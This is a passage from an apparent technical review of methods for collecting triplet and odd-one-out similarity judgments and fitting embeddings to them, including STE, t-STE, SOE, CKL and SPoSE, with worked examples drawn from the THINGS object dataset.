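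Studdiford and colleagues needed a map of 128 concepts in 30 dimensions for each of their 77 models. They say that mapping n concepts in d dimensions takes n·d·log₂(n)² answers, which they calculate as at least 26,900. Since log₂ 128 is 7, the formula as printed gives 128 × 30 × 49 = 188,160. Without the square it gives 26,880, which matches their figure. They collected 35,000 answers per model and held out 20%, so they fitted each map to 28,000. That is slightly more than the unsquared formula requires, but only about 15% of what the squared one requires.

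| Set | Dimensions | Coordinates (nd) | nd ln n | nd log₂ n | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 medical studies | 2 | 116 | 471 | 680 | 1,160 |
| 128 concepts | 30 | 3,840 | 18,600 | 26,880 | 35,000 per model |
| 1,854 THINGS objects | 49 | 90,846 | 684,000 | 986,000 | 1.5 million, later 4.7 million |

All three studies collected at least 1.5 times nd ln n answers. Each THINGS answer also provides more information, because an odd-one-out answer contains two anchored answers.

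### Random and balanced sets

Drawing triplets uniformly at random is the simplest approach, and both Jain and colleagues' theorem and the formula for odd-one-out questions assume it. It also makes testing easy, because any random subset of the answers is a fair sample of all possible questions.

The main flaw of random sampling is uneven coverage. In 1.5 million random triplets, each pair of THINGS objects appears together 2.6 times on average, but about 7% of pairs never appear together. A balanced incomplete block design avoids this by choosing triplets so that every pair appears together equally often. If each pair appears once, the design needs n(n − 1)/6 triplets for n items, because there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and each triplet covers three. For 21 items that is 70 triplets, the number Bonnardel and colleagues used for 21 colours.

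Balanced designs don't exist for every combination of item count and repetitions per pair. With 53 items, the smallest one shows each pair three times and takes 1,378 triplets. With 1,854 items, the smallest shows each pair twice and takes about 1.15 million. The number of triplets grows with the square of n regardless of how many dimensions the map has, so a balanced design is wasteful for a large set that fits on a map with few dimensions. It is most useful for a few dozen items, where a hundred random triplets could easily neglect some items. In a large study, the missing pairs can usually be inferred from a map fitted to the other answers.

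### Choosing questions as the answers come in

An adaptive method uses the answers so far to pick the next question. Jamieson and Nowak's version asks a question only if the earlier answers don't already imply the answer. If a judge says that red is closer to purple than to green, and closer to green than to grey, the method infers that red is closer to purple than to grey and skips that question. This saves many questions if the judge makes no mistakes, but real judges do, and because the method never checks what it infers, one wrong answer can lead to several wrong inferences. Jamieson and Nowak's work on ranking includes a variant that tolerates errors.

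The crowd kernel, the method of Tamuz and colleagues, allows for errors from the start. It begins with about 10 random questions with each item as the anchor and fits a map to the answers. It then goes through the items one at a time. For item a, it treats the positions of all other items as known and assumes that a lies at one of them, with probabilities that depend on the answers about a so far. For a possible question "is a more like b or c?", it calculates the information gain,

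H(ρ) − p·H(ρ_b) − (1 − p)·H(ρ_c).

Here ρ is the current set of probabilities for a's position, and ρ_b and ρ_c are what it would become after answers b and c. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and p is the predicted chance of answer b. The method samples pairs at random, asks the question with the largest gain, and refits the map, typically repeating this for 25 rounds.

Tamuz and colleagues explain that choosing questions whose predicted answers are closest to 50/50 is not enough, because some of those questions reveal nothing about where an item lies. Suppose a could be at any of four positions with equal probability, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and a judge is asked whether a is more like b or c. If the judge would certainly answer b for two of the positions and c for the other two, the answer removes 1 bit. If a is equally unlike b and c at all four positions, the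 judge will guess, and the answer removes nothing. The predicted answer is 50/50 in both cases. If the judge follows the true position only 80% of the time, the first question removes 0.28 bits.

Tamuz and colleagues asked 10 random and 25 adaptive questions per item, or 35n questions for n items. The rule from the simulations, 2 × nd ln n, gives the same total at about 340 items for the three-dimensional maps they fitted, so their budget is close to the rule for sets of a few hundred images. They put the cost at about 15 cents per item.

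Choosing questions adaptively helps most when the items fall into clusters. Tamuz and colleagues consider n items in k equal clusters, where people can compare three items from the same cluster but guess otherwise. If placing an item within its cluster takes q comparisons, adaptive selection needs on the order of n(k + q) questions, and random selection needs on the order of nk²q. With 1,000 items, 20 clusters and q = 10, that is 30,000 against 4 million, ignoring constants. Random selection needs more because only one random triplet in k² has all three items in the same cluster. This is an idealised case, but they also report that their method cost less than a non-adaptive one in experiments with real images.

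Adaptive selection has drawbacks too. It depends on the model used to predict the answers, and a model that fits well can still lead to poor questions. Tamuz and colleagues found this with a logistic model, which reproduced sensible features of their images. When an item could have been at either b or c, selection based on this model favored comparing it with two points farther apart instead of with b and c. The crowd kernel's criterion also counts only the information an answer gives about the anchor's position, as *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (2019) describes, although the answer gives information about the other two items as well.

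Adaptively chosen triplets are also not a representative sample of all triplets. If a method favours hard questions, a map's accuracy on them will understate its accuracy in general. Researchers who choose triplets adaptively, whether with the crowd kernel or with Salmon, an open-source tool for running triplet studies, should therefore reserve part of the budget for random triplets and test on those.

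### Landmarks

Another approach locates every item relative to a few items called landmarks. Ghosh, Chen and Yue (2019), in *Landmark Ordinal Embedding*, choose d + 3 landmarks at random. For each one, they collect comparisons of the form "is the landmark closer to j or to k?" and estimate the distances from that landmark to all the other items, up to an unknown constant. The geometry of flat space determines these constants, and the method then places each item by its distances to the landmarks.

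Ghosh and colleagues' method saves computing time but needs more answers. They prove that some multiple of d⁸ n log n answers is enough to place n items in d dimensions. They believe the power of d could be much lower, but under the proven bound, going from two dimensions to four multiplies the number of answers by 256. In a simulation with 100,000 items, other methods took about six times as long to reach the same accuracy, but the simulation used 200 × n log n answers, or about 230 million, which is more than any study could collect from people. The method makes more sense for data from search logs, or for making a quick starting map that a slower method then improves.

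Vankadara and colleagues found no consistent advantage for landmark methods in either accuracy or running time. For one such method, they chose the initial triplets at random because the recommended way of choosing them made fitting much slower. Landmarks also work poorly for clustered items, because the judge can only guess when, for example, the anchor is a colour and both options are animals.

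Random triplets are a sound default for most studies. Adaptive selection is worthwhile if the items form many clusters, if each answer is expensive, or if the researcher can collect far fewer than 2 × nd log n answers and trusts the model that picks the questions.

### Repeating a question or asking a new one

For fitting a map on a fixed budget, asking each judge a different question is usually better than asking several judges the same one. Suppose judges answer an anchored question correctly 75% of the time and nothing is known about the answer beforehand. One answer then provides 0.19 bits. Three answers to three unrelated questions provide 0.57 bits, while three answers to the same question provide 0.45, because they partly repeat one another. Twenty-five answers to one question can never provide more than 1 bit, while answers to 25 different questions could provide up to 4.7.

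This comparison assumes that the answers to the new questions are as uncertain as the answer to the repeated one. Late in an adaptive study, when most remaining questions have predictable answers, repeating a hard question can be better than asking a new one.

Measuring how often judges disagree still requires repeating some questions, but the repeats can be a small share of the total. The 25,000 repeated answers in the THINGS test set add less than 2% to the number of answers in the main dataset.

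## Fitting positions in space to anchored answers

The researcher has a long list of choices, some of which contradict each other, and wants to find positions for the items that fit these choices as well as possible. Several of the main methods use a model that statisticians built for ranking things by comparing them two at a time.

### One score per item

Bradley and Terry introduced the model in 1952. Each item i has a score z_i, and the probability that i beats j in a comparison is

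P(i beats j) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_i) + e^(z_j)).

Item i's strength is e^(z_i), and the ratio of two items' strengths gives the odds that the first beats the second. Suppose people compare campaign advertisements and call A more negative than B three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is ln 3, or about 1.1, above B's. If B also beats C three times out of four, A's score is about 2.2 above C's. The model then predicts that A would beat C nine times out of ten, even if nobody compared the two.

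Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. It doesn't take many comparisons. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, used the model to score 935 campaign advertisements from online workers' comparisons of 9,489 pairs, about 2% of all possible pairs.

### Pairs of items as contestants

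In an anchored question the contestants are pairs. "Is the cup more like the mug or the teaspoon?" is a contest between the pair cup–mug and the pair cup–teaspoon, and the more similar pair should win. Write D(i,j) for the squared distance between items i and j on the map, and let the strength of a pair be e^(−D(i,j)), so that close pairs are strong. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(i is closer to j than to k) = e^(−D(i,j)) / (e^(−D(i,j)) + e^(−D(i,k))) = 1 / (1 + e^(D(i,j) − D(i,k))).

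This is the logistic triplet model. It is the same model as before, with −D(i,j) as the score of the pair.

The scores have to come from points in space, which leaves fewer unknowns than giving every pair a free score. For 53 items, free scores would mean 53 × 52 / 2 = 1,378 unknowns, while a flat map has 106 coordinates. For THINGS in 49 dimensions, the count falls from 1.7 million to about 91,000. The positions also give a distance for pairs that no question included, because other questions have determined where both items are. A free score for such a pair would have no data behind it.

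### What each method charges for an answer

All the methods below assign a loss to each answer and try to find the positions that minimize the total. For the answer "i is closer to j than to k", let a be the squared distance from the anchor i to the chosen item j, and b the squared distance from i to the rejected item k. The positions agree with the answer when a is smaller than b.

*Generalized Non-metric Multidimensional Scaling*, by Agarwal, Lanckriet and colleagues, proposed GNMDS. The method aims to make the squared distance b exceed the squared distance a by at least 1, and it penalizes any shortfall. It also adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the points' squared distances from the centre, which keeps the map compact and tends to reduce the number of dimensions. Soft ordinal embedding (SOE), which Terada and von Luxburg published in 2014, applies a similar penalty to the plain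 distances √a and √b.

The other three methods give each answer a probability p and a loss of −ln p, so minimising the total loss is the same as maximising the likelihood. Stochastic triplet embedding (STE) uses the logistic triplet model. Van der Maaten and Weinberger (2012) introduced it in *Stochastic Triplet Embedding*, along with a variant, t-STE, that replaces e^(−a) with (1 + a/α)^(−(α+1)/2), which falls more slowly as a grows. They set α to one less than the number of dimensions, so α is 1 in two dimensions. The crowd kernel (CKL), which Tamuz and colleagues used to choose their questions, sets p = (μ + b) / (2μ + a + b), where μ is a small positive number.

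The table gives the cost of one answer in four cases. The costs have different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Cost of one answer | a = 1, b = 2 | a = 10, b = 11 | a = 1, b = 11 | a = 11, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMDS | max(0, 1 + a − b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| SOE | max(0, 1 + √a − √b) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0 | 3.32 |
| STE | ln(1 + e^(a − b)) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
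| CKL, μ = 0.05 | ln((2μ + a + b) / (μ + b)) | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 2.44 |
| t-STE, flat map | ln((2 + a + b) / (1 + b)) | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.95 |

The signs are worth checking before programming these methods, because later papers contain misprints. The main text of Vankadara and colleagues' survey prints the GNMDS loss with a and b swapped, which would put the chosen item farther from the anchor than the rejected one. It also gives CKL as minimising p, when CKL should maximise p. In van der Maaten and Weinberger's summary of GNMDS, a can exceed b by up to 1 without penalty, so a map with every item at the same point would fit perfectly. The original GNMDS paper by Agarwal and colleagues has the correct sign.

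### What the formulas assume about judges

With squared distances of 1 and 2, STE predicts that 73% of answers will be the closer item, and CKL with μ = 0.05 predicts 66%. With squared distances of 10 and 11, STE still predicts 73%, but CKL predicts only 52%.

Under STE, a judge's accuracy depends only on the difference b − a, which equals twice the distance between j and k multiplied by the anchor's distance from the boundary midway between them. So STE judges are accurate when the two options are far apart and the anchor lies clearly on one side of that boundary.

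If μ is negligible, the odds of choosing j under CKL are b to a, so only the ratio matters. A CKL judge picks the closer option two times in three whether a and b are 10 and 20 or 1 and 2. An STE judge would almost never get 10 against 20 wrong. The ratio rule seems more natural when both options are far from the anchor. People asked whether a cup is more like a whale or a violin may have little to go on, even if one is somewhat closer. STE can represent that uncertainty only by putting the whale and the violin at nearly equal distances from the cup.

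In two dimensions, t-STE and CKL are the same model. With α = 1, the t-STE probability simplifies to (1 + b) / (2 + a + b), which is CKL with μ = 1. If the map can have any size, the value of μ doesn't matter, because dividing μ and all squared distances by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. Differences between published two-dimensional maps from the two methods must therefore have other causes. One is that CKL, as van der Maaten and Weinberger describe it, keeps every item at distance 1 from the origin. As the number of dimensions grows, t-STE approaches STE, apart from the size of the map.

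GNMDS and SOE make no assumption about how often judges err, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a rule for errors. But the resulting map can predict only which option a judge will pick, not how likely that choice is.

A probability rule also determines the map's size, which the choices alone do not. If an STE map doubles in size, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 4 and 8, and the predicted share of answers for the closer item rises from 73% to 98%. An STE map fitted to consistent judges is therefore larger than one fitted to inconsistent judges. If the answers contain no contradictions, the likelihood keeps rising as the map grows, and only the stopping rule ends the growth.

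The logistic curve is a convention, and Ghosh and colleagues note that the normal distribution is the other common choice. Maximum likelihood difference scaling (MLDS), which vision scientists use, assumes that errors are normally distributed and that the items lie on a line in a known order, such as patches of increasing contrast. Haghiri and colleagues compared it with STE, t-STE and Terada and von Luxburg's method on simulated judges. MLDS was more accurate when the perceived scale rose steadily, although its advantage nearly vanished with more answers. It failed on a scale that reversed direction, where the other methods still worked.

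### Answers that contradict the rest

Some answers come from careless or unusual judges and will contradict any sensible map, so it matters how heavily a method penalises violations. STE maximises ln p, so its penalty keeps growing as a violation gets larger. Van der Maaten and Weinberger say that the penalty is nearly constant for large violations, and Haghiri and colleagues repeat this, but that is true of the probability p, which levels off near zero, and not of ln p. In the table, an answer with a = 11 and b = 1 has a penalty of 10, about 32 times that of a routine answer with a = 1 and b = 2.

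If a grows to 101 while b stays at 1, the loss rises from 10 to 100 under STE, from 11 to 101 under GNMDS, and from 3.3 to 10 under SOE, but only from 1.9 to 4.0 under t-STE. The t-STE formula therefore implies that one eccentric answer distorts its map the least of the four.

t-STE also keeps pulling the chosen item closer after the map already agrees with the answer. With a = 1 and b = 11, its loss is still 0.15, while the loss is practically zero under STE and exactly zero under SOE. Van der Maaten and Weinberger designed it this way so that similar items would form tight groups. They tested it on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, using 100,000 triplets generated from pixel differences. On two-dimensional maps, GNMDS, CKL, STE and t-STE all predicted between 63% and 66% of held-out triplets. When they used each digit's nearest neighbour on the map to guess its label, the error rate was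 66% with t-STE and more than 80% with the others. Random guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time.

Maps that predict triplets equally well can thus have different neighbourhoods. It is doubtful that t-STE generally produces better ones. Vankadara and colleagues found that STE beat it on seven of ten datasets, both in recovering the original positions and in classifying items by their neighbours. Their results may differ from van der Maaten and Weinberger's because the triplets were chosen differently. In van der Maaten and Weinberger's digit experiment, the closer option was always one of the anchor's 50 nearest neighbours, while Vankadara and colleagues drew all three items at random.

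### Why the margin can't be zero

The 1 in the GNMDS and SOE formulas is a margin, the amount by which the rejected item has to be farther away than the chosen one. Without it, SOE's loss for each answer would be max(0, √a − √b), which is zero when all the items are at the same point. For any map that disagreed with some of the answers, halving all the distances would halve the loss, so minimizing the loss would make the items collapse together.

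The four items on a line from the first section, at 0, 1, 3 and 7, give twelve error-free answers. In all twelve comparisons, the rejected item is farther from the anchor than the chosen item by at least the margin of 1, so the SOE loss is zero. If the map shrinks to half its size (0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5), four of the comparisons fall short of the margin by 0.5 each, and the loss is 2. If all four items are at the same point, the loss is 12. With a margin of zero, all three maps would have zero loss.

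The margin doesn't have to be 1, because doubling it in SOE only doubles the size of the best map. The margin also doesn't determine which of several consistent maps is right. The positions 0, 0.1, 1 and 7 give the same twelve answers as 0, 1, 3 and 7, and when enlarged tenfold they also satisfy every margin. SOE cannot distinguish the two maps, so the one it produces depends on the starting positions.

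### What frequencies reveal, and the missing constant

If judges err in the way the logistic model assumes, and enough of them answer each question, the frequencies of their answers show how much squared distances differ. Under this model, the log odds of judging i closer to j than to k equal D(i,k) − D(i,j), where D is squared distance. If 73% of people say that i is closer to j, then D(i,k) is larger than D(i,j) by about 1. Error-free answers would show only that it is larger.

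The differences D(i,j) − D(i,k) determine every squared distance up to a single constant added to all of them, as Jain and colleagues prove. With i as the anchor, the answers form an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking of the other items, which gives their squared distances from i up to an unknown constant, as in Ghosh and colleagues' landmark method. Each anchor has its own constant, but the distance from i to j equals the distance from j to i, which links the constants of any two anchors and leaves only one. Adding the same number to every squared distance changes none of the differences, so the answers cannot determine that last constant.

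Requiring a low dimension removes this last ambiguity. Three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have squared distances of 1, 4 and 9. Adding 5 to each squared distance makes the distances √6 ≈ 2.45, 3 and √14 ≈ 3.74. The two shorter distances now add up to more than the longest, so the items form a triangle and no longer fit on a line. Subtracting 0.5 from each original squared distance makes the distances 0.71, 1.87 and 2.92. The two shorter distances then add up to less than the longest, which is impossible for points in any number of dimensions. Only the original squared distances fit on a line.

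Jain and colleagues prove that this works generally if there are more than d + 2 items in d dimensions, and they give a formula for the constant. Subtracting the average squared distance from every off-diagonal entry in the table of squared distances gives a new table, and the constant to add back is the second-largest eigenvalue of that table. The maximum likelihood estimate therefore approaches the true map as the number of answers grows, apart from shift, rotation and reflection.

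Agarwal and colleagues prove that, without a limit on the dimension, points in space can reproduce the order of any symmetric table of dissimilarities. Adding a large enough constant to every dissimilarity between different items turns the table into squared distances between real points and keeps all comparisons in the right order. But such points usually need many dimensions, and the distances become nearly equal. For example, adding 1,000 to dissimilarities of 1, 4 and 9 and taking square roots gives distances of 31.6, 31.7 and 31.8. A perfect fit in many dimensions is therefore weak evidence that the map describes the items, so the choice of dimension needs its own check.

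Recovering distances from choice frequencies also depends on using the right rule. If judges follow CKL with μ = 0.05 and the true squared distances are 10 and 11, they choose the closer item 52% of the time. Fitting STE to that frequency gives a difference of 0.09 between the squared distances instead of 1. An STE map fitted to these judges' answers would therefore make the differences between large distances too small, although it could still put the distances in the right order.

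Large distances remain uncertain even if the rule is correct. Agreement of 99.9% corresponds to a difference of 6.9 in squared distance and 99.99% to a difference of 9.2, but telling the two apart would take thousands of answers to the same question. The gap between well-separated clusters, such as colours and animals, is therefore still mostly an artifact of the method.

### Running the fit

To search for the best positions, the researcher first chooses the number of dimensions and gives each item random coordinates close to the origin. According to van der Maaten and Weinberger, the advantage of starting close to the origin is that no answer is badly violated at first, so one that becomes badly violated later must contradict several others.

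The program then computes the gradient, which is how the total loss would change if each item moved slightly. In STE, each answer moves the chosen item towards the anchor and the rejected item away from it, in proportion to the item's distance from the anchor and to q = 1 − p, the probability that the current map gives to the opposite answer. The anchor moves in the direction from the rejected item to the chosen one. Answers that the map already predicts with confidence have a small q, so they barely move the items.

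Suppose the anchor is at 0, the chosen item at 2 and the rejected item at 1. The squared distances are a = 4 and b = 1, so p is about 0.05 and q is about 0.95. With a step size of 0.1, each movement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.19 times the relevant distance. The chosen item moves from 2 to 1.62, the rejected item from 1 to 1.19, and the anchor from 0 to 0.19. The probability of the observed answer rises from 5% to 26% in one step. In a real fit, the program adds up the movements from many answers before applying them, so contradictory answers partly cancel.

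With a large dataset, each step can use a random batch of answers. Vankadara and colleagues used batches of up to a million, so most human studies would fit in a single batch. They ran most methods with Adam, a standard algorithm that adjusts the step size for each coordinate. A poor step size can make a good method look bad, so they tried a range of step sizes for each method on a small test set before the main comparison.

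The program repeats these steps until the map stops improving. Van der Maaten and Weinberger set a limit of 1,000 steps. When measuring running times, Vankadara and colleagues stopped once the share of wrongly predicted answers was changing by less than half a percentage point. This loose rule is adequate for comparing methods, but it could end a slow fit early. For a final map, it is safer to watch the loss as well.

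Finally, the researcher repeats the whole fit from new random starts, because the search can end in a local optimum, a map that no small movement of the points improves even though a better map exists. Haghiri and colleagues ran every method ten times and kept the map that violated the fewest answers. Repeating the fit takes little time for a typical study on current hardware, but on the 2017 desktop computer they used, STE took about 30 minutes to place 100 items using 2,000 answers.

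For some methods, the program can avoid getting stuck in a poor local optimum by adjusting the Gram matrix instead of the positions. The Gram matrix is a table K containing the inner product of every pair of positions (the sum of the products of their coordinates). The squared distance between i and j is K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij, which makes the GNMDS and STE loss functions convex in K, so any local optimum is a global one. After each step, the program has to change K to the nearest table that real points could produce.

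The guarantee holds only without a strict limit on the number of dimensions, because forcing K to describe points in exactly d dimensions makes the problem non-convex again. Even so, in simulations with 64 items, Jain and colleagues found that keeping only the d largest eigenvalues of K after each step gave nearly the same results as moving the items directly, and was about ten times as fast. K also has n² entries, and Vankadara and colleagues could not run the methods based on it for more than 10,000 items.

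### Which method works best

Vankadara and colleagues' survey, the source of the 2 × nd log n rule, is also the broadest comparison of these methods, covering ten algorithms, 15 datasets and about 500 experiments. The datasets range from flat shapes with a few hundred points to images of digits and clothing and a table of 581,012 patches of forest. For each method, the researchers measured the errors on new triplets, the distance from the original map, how well a point's neighbours predicted its label, and the running time.

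When the answers were error-free, SOE had the lowest error on new triplets in all six datasets of the main comparison. It was also among the best at preserving neighbourhoods, and its error hardly grew as the number of items increased. GNMDS and CKL were fast but inaccurate. On the three datasets small enough for them, GNMDS got 20% to 35% of new triplets wrong, and CKL 16% to 35%. FORTE, a method by Jain and colleagues that uses the same loss function as STE, got only 4% to 7% wrong, but in one case it took 5.5 hours, compared with 25 seconds for GNMDS. The researchers' own neural network was slower than SOE and no more accurate.

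CKL's poor result seems to come more from optimizing the Gram matrix than from its assumption about judges. When Vankadara and colleagues optimized the item positions directly with the same loss function, the errors were much closer to those of the best methods.

Local optima were less of a problem than many researchers had feared. Finding the best map is hard in the worst case, and the loss functions of SOE and t-STE are not convex. But if error-free answers came from a map with the same number of dimensions, a perfect solution exists, and a method that violates almost no answers must have found one. SOE did so on nearly every dataset. On a set of 7,291 handwritten digits, it violated 0.1% of the answers it was fitted to, compared with 2.6% for STE and 3.7% for t-STE. The neural network got stuck on a larger set of digits although its loss function was almost the same as SOE's, so the loss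 function alone doesn't explain why SOE avoids getting stuck. The survey conjectures that every local optimum of SOE is a best solution, but nobody had proved this when it was written. With human answers there is no perfect map, and a researcher cannot tell from the violations whether a fit is stuck, so several random starts are still a sensible precaution.

The ranking changed when the simulated judges made mistakes. In one kind of error, each answer flipped with a fixed probability, however easy the question was. In the other, random noise changed the two distances before the comparison, so errors were concentrated on close calls. With few errors, SOE was still best or tied for best. With a moderate or high rate of either kind, SOE, STE, t-STE and the direct version of CKL were about equally good, and all of them beat the methods based on the Gram matrix, the landmark methods and the neural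 network.

Human data probably fall in the noisier range, where the choice among the four good methods makes little difference. Agarwal and colleagues showed 75 people pictures of a rabbit figure rendered in 55 materials and asked whether the middle picture looked more like the left or the right one. From 15,000 answers, GNMDS produced a map with glossy materials on one side and matte ones on the other, and brightness changing from top to bottom. The map got 21.3% of held-out answers wrong, compared with 37.5% for distances between the materials' physical measurements.

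The map's 21.3% error rate is between 4 and 12 points above the lowest possible, which leaves some room for a better method or more data. Agarwal and colleagues call the map nearly the best possible because two people disagreed on about 17% of the questions, but a map that predicts the majority's choice can make fewer errors than that. If all questions were equally hard, only about 9% of answers would go against the majority. That share reaches 17% only if people agree perfectly on some questions and guess on all the rest.

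STE with several random starts is a reasonable default for human answers. It did as well as the alternatives under realistic error rates, and it gives probabilities that a researcher can compare with how often people agree. If judges disagree much more about remote items than STE predicts, the direct version of CKL is worth trying. It is uncertain whether t-STE's tolerance of eccentric answers helps in practice, since the survey found no clear benefit. SOE is the better choice if the answers are nearly free of contradictions and the researcher needs only the map.

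These methods can also use odd-one-out answers, since each implies two anchored answers. But splitting an answer this way counts one decision as two independent ones. Models based on inner products avoid this by treating the answer as a single choice among three pairs.

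## Estimating similarities from odd-one-out answers

The simplest way to turn odd-one-out answers into similarities is to count how often judges kept each pair together. If a pair appeared in m answered triplets and judges kept it together in c of them, its similarity is about c/m. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, smooth this share slightly:

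s(i,j) = (c + 1) / (m + 2).

A pair that appeared in 8 triplets gets 0.1 instead of 0 if judges never kept it together, and 0.9 instead of 1 if they always did. Pairs that appeared in no triplet stay blank.

Counting is enough if a study can ask about every triplet. In *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) did this for 48 THINGS objects from 48 different categories. They collected 43,200 answers to all 17,296 triplets, so each pair has about 115 answers and appeared with every possible third object. The standard error of a share is about 0.04. For all 1,854 objects, even the largest THINGS dataset has only about 8 answers per pair, which raises the standard error to about 0.17. A pair with a true share of one third could easily be estimated at one eighth or one half.

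With so few answers, the smoothing also introduces a bias. Every answer keeps exactly one of three pairs, so the average share is one third, but the formula pulls each share towards one half. A pair with a true share of 0.05 gets an average estimate of 0.14 with 8 answers and 0.06 with 115. Using m + 3 in the denominator would still pull the estimates, but towards one third.

The share also depends on which third items appear with the pair. In the word list that is half colours and half animals, suppose judges always keep red and green together when the third word is an animal, but only 10% of the time when it is another colour. The share over the whole list is 0.55. If 6 of the 8 third words shown with the pair are animals, the expected share is 0.78, and if only 2 are, it is 0.33. Asking more people about the same eight triplets would make the estimate more precise but would not correct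 this error. A study that relies on counting should therefore show each pair with as many different third items as possible.

Anchored answers allow a similar shortcut. Kleindessner and von Luxburg score two items by how similarly they rank all the other items from nearest to farthest. On simulated sets of 400 points, the scores reproduced the visible clusters, but the researchers used about 3.2 million answers, covering 10% of all possible questions. By the rule of 2 × nd log n, fitting a two-dimensional map would take fewer than 10,000. With few answers, two items rarely have answers to the same comparison, so nearly all the scores are close to zero.

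### Predicting the choice among three pairs

Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a model in which answers about one pair also provide information about others. Their method, Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), gives each item a list of numbers, none of them negative, for how strongly it has each of several properties. The similarity of two items is the inner product of their lists. Here is an example with made-up values:

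| | Food or drink | Red | Comes in a container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Milk | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Lipstick | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Tomato and milk have a similarity of 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 2.0. Tomato and lipstick have 1.0, and milk and lipstick have 0.5. The probability that a judge keeps items i and j together and picks k as the odd one is

P = e^(S_ij) / (e^(S_ij) + e^(S_ik) + e^(S_jk)),

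where S is the similarity. This function is called a softmax, and it extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two contestants to three. In the example, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76. The model therefore predicts that 63% of judges will pick lipstick, 23% milk and 14% tomato.

If wine, at (1.5, 0.5, 1), replaces the lipstick, the probability that a judge keeps tomato and milk together falls from 63% to 11%. Tomato still has a similarity of 2.0 to milk, and it has the same similarity to wine, but milk and wine have a similarity of 4.0. The raw share of triplets in which judges keep tomato and milk together therefore depends on how often each third item appears, while the fitted similarity is the same in both cases.

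As with STE, the size of the similarities reflects how consistent the judges are. If all three similarities in the first example doubled, to 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities would be 84%, 11% and 4%. Zheng and colleagues put no upper limit on the values, so the model can represent pairs that people almost always keep together. They also tried distances instead of inner products, which gave slightly worse predictions.

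The inner product depends only on the features two items share. It corresponds to Tversky's formula with the weights for distinctive features set to zero, so the fact that milk comes in a container does not make it less similar to a tomato. A feature that only one of the two items has affects the odd-one-out choice only if the third item shares it.

A researcher can also use the fitted lists to estimate the shares that counting could not provide. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) calculate the similarity of two objects as the predicted probability that a judge keeps them together, averaged over all 1,852 possible third objects. For two animals, averaging only over other animals gives their similarity when all the alternatives are animals.

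### The sparsity penalty and nameable dimensions

To fit the lists, SPoSE minimises

−(sum of ln P over all answers) + λ × (sum of all values in all lists).

The second term is a sparsity penalty, which keeps a value above zero only if it improves the predictions enough. The researcher chooses λ by testing several settings on answers kept out of the fitting. (Zheng and colleagues' printed formula lacks the first minus sign, without which the method would look for the worst predictions. Muttenthaler and colleagues print it correctly.)

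The penalty also limits the number of dimensions by making the method merge those that are nearly the same. Suppose two dimensions both have the value 1 for every bird and 0 for everything else. Together they add 2 to the similarity of any two birds. A single dimension with the value √2 ≈ 1.41 would add just as much, but the penalty per bird would fall from 2λ to 1.41λ. A penalty on squared values would be the same either way, so it wouldn't favor merging. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions, and after fitting they discarded those whose values had shrunk almost to zero. However, the penalty can also merge two different properties into one dimension if they usually occur together.

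SPoSE's dimensions can be individually meaningful, unlike the axes of a map fitted to distances. Rotating the axes doesn't change inner products, but it usually produces negative values, which SPoSE doesn't allow. In the tomato example, rotating the "food or drink" and "red" axes by 45 degrees preserves every similarity but gives either milk or lipstick a negative value. When some items have only the first property and others have only the second, any rotation of the two axes produces a negative value.

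Sparse, non-negative dimensions are easier to name because a zero means the property is absent, and no dimension can cancel another. Someone can look at the objects with the highest values and say what they share. Most objects also need only a few dimensions. In Zheng and colleagues' fit to the THINGS answers, the median object had 14 non-zero values out of 49.

There is some evidence that the named dimensions are meaningful. Zheng and colleagues predicted each dimension from lists of properties, such as "is a tool" or "made of metal", that people in another study had written down for 496 of the objects. The median correlation between a dimension and its prediction was 0.58. In a later test, described in Georgetown University's *How the mind sees the world*, participants rated objects along the dimensions after seeing only example images with high and low values, without the names. These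 ratings predicted how similar people found pairs of objects. The labels are less certain, because one researcher wrote them for the 66 dimensions of the latest THINGS embedding, although that researcher's labels for the earlier version mostly agreed with participants' labels.

### The THINGS answers

For THINGS, online workers saw three photographs side by side, without captions, and clicked on the odd one out. They were told to focus on the object but were given no hint about what should make it odd. About 5.5 million answers came from 14,025 people. Hebart and colleagues excluded 15% of the answers for quality reasons, leaving 4,699,160 from 12,340 people. They chose triplets at random but balanced them so that each pair of objects appeared about equally often. Every pair appeared at least once, and 98.5% appeared at least six times.

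Each object had only one photograph, so the results describe the photographs as much as the concepts. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* gives the example of an apple, where values based on a photograph of a red one may not apply to a green one.

Zheng and colleagues fitted SPoSE to the first 1.45 million answers and obtained 49 dimensions. Some correspond to categories (animals, food, furniture), some to materials (metal, wood), and some to visible qualities, such as being red. The embedding predicted 63.7% of the test-set answers. The ceiling was 67.3%, so the embedding achieved 89% of the possible improvement over chance. 300-number vectors for each object, derived from how words are used in text, predicted only 49.3%.

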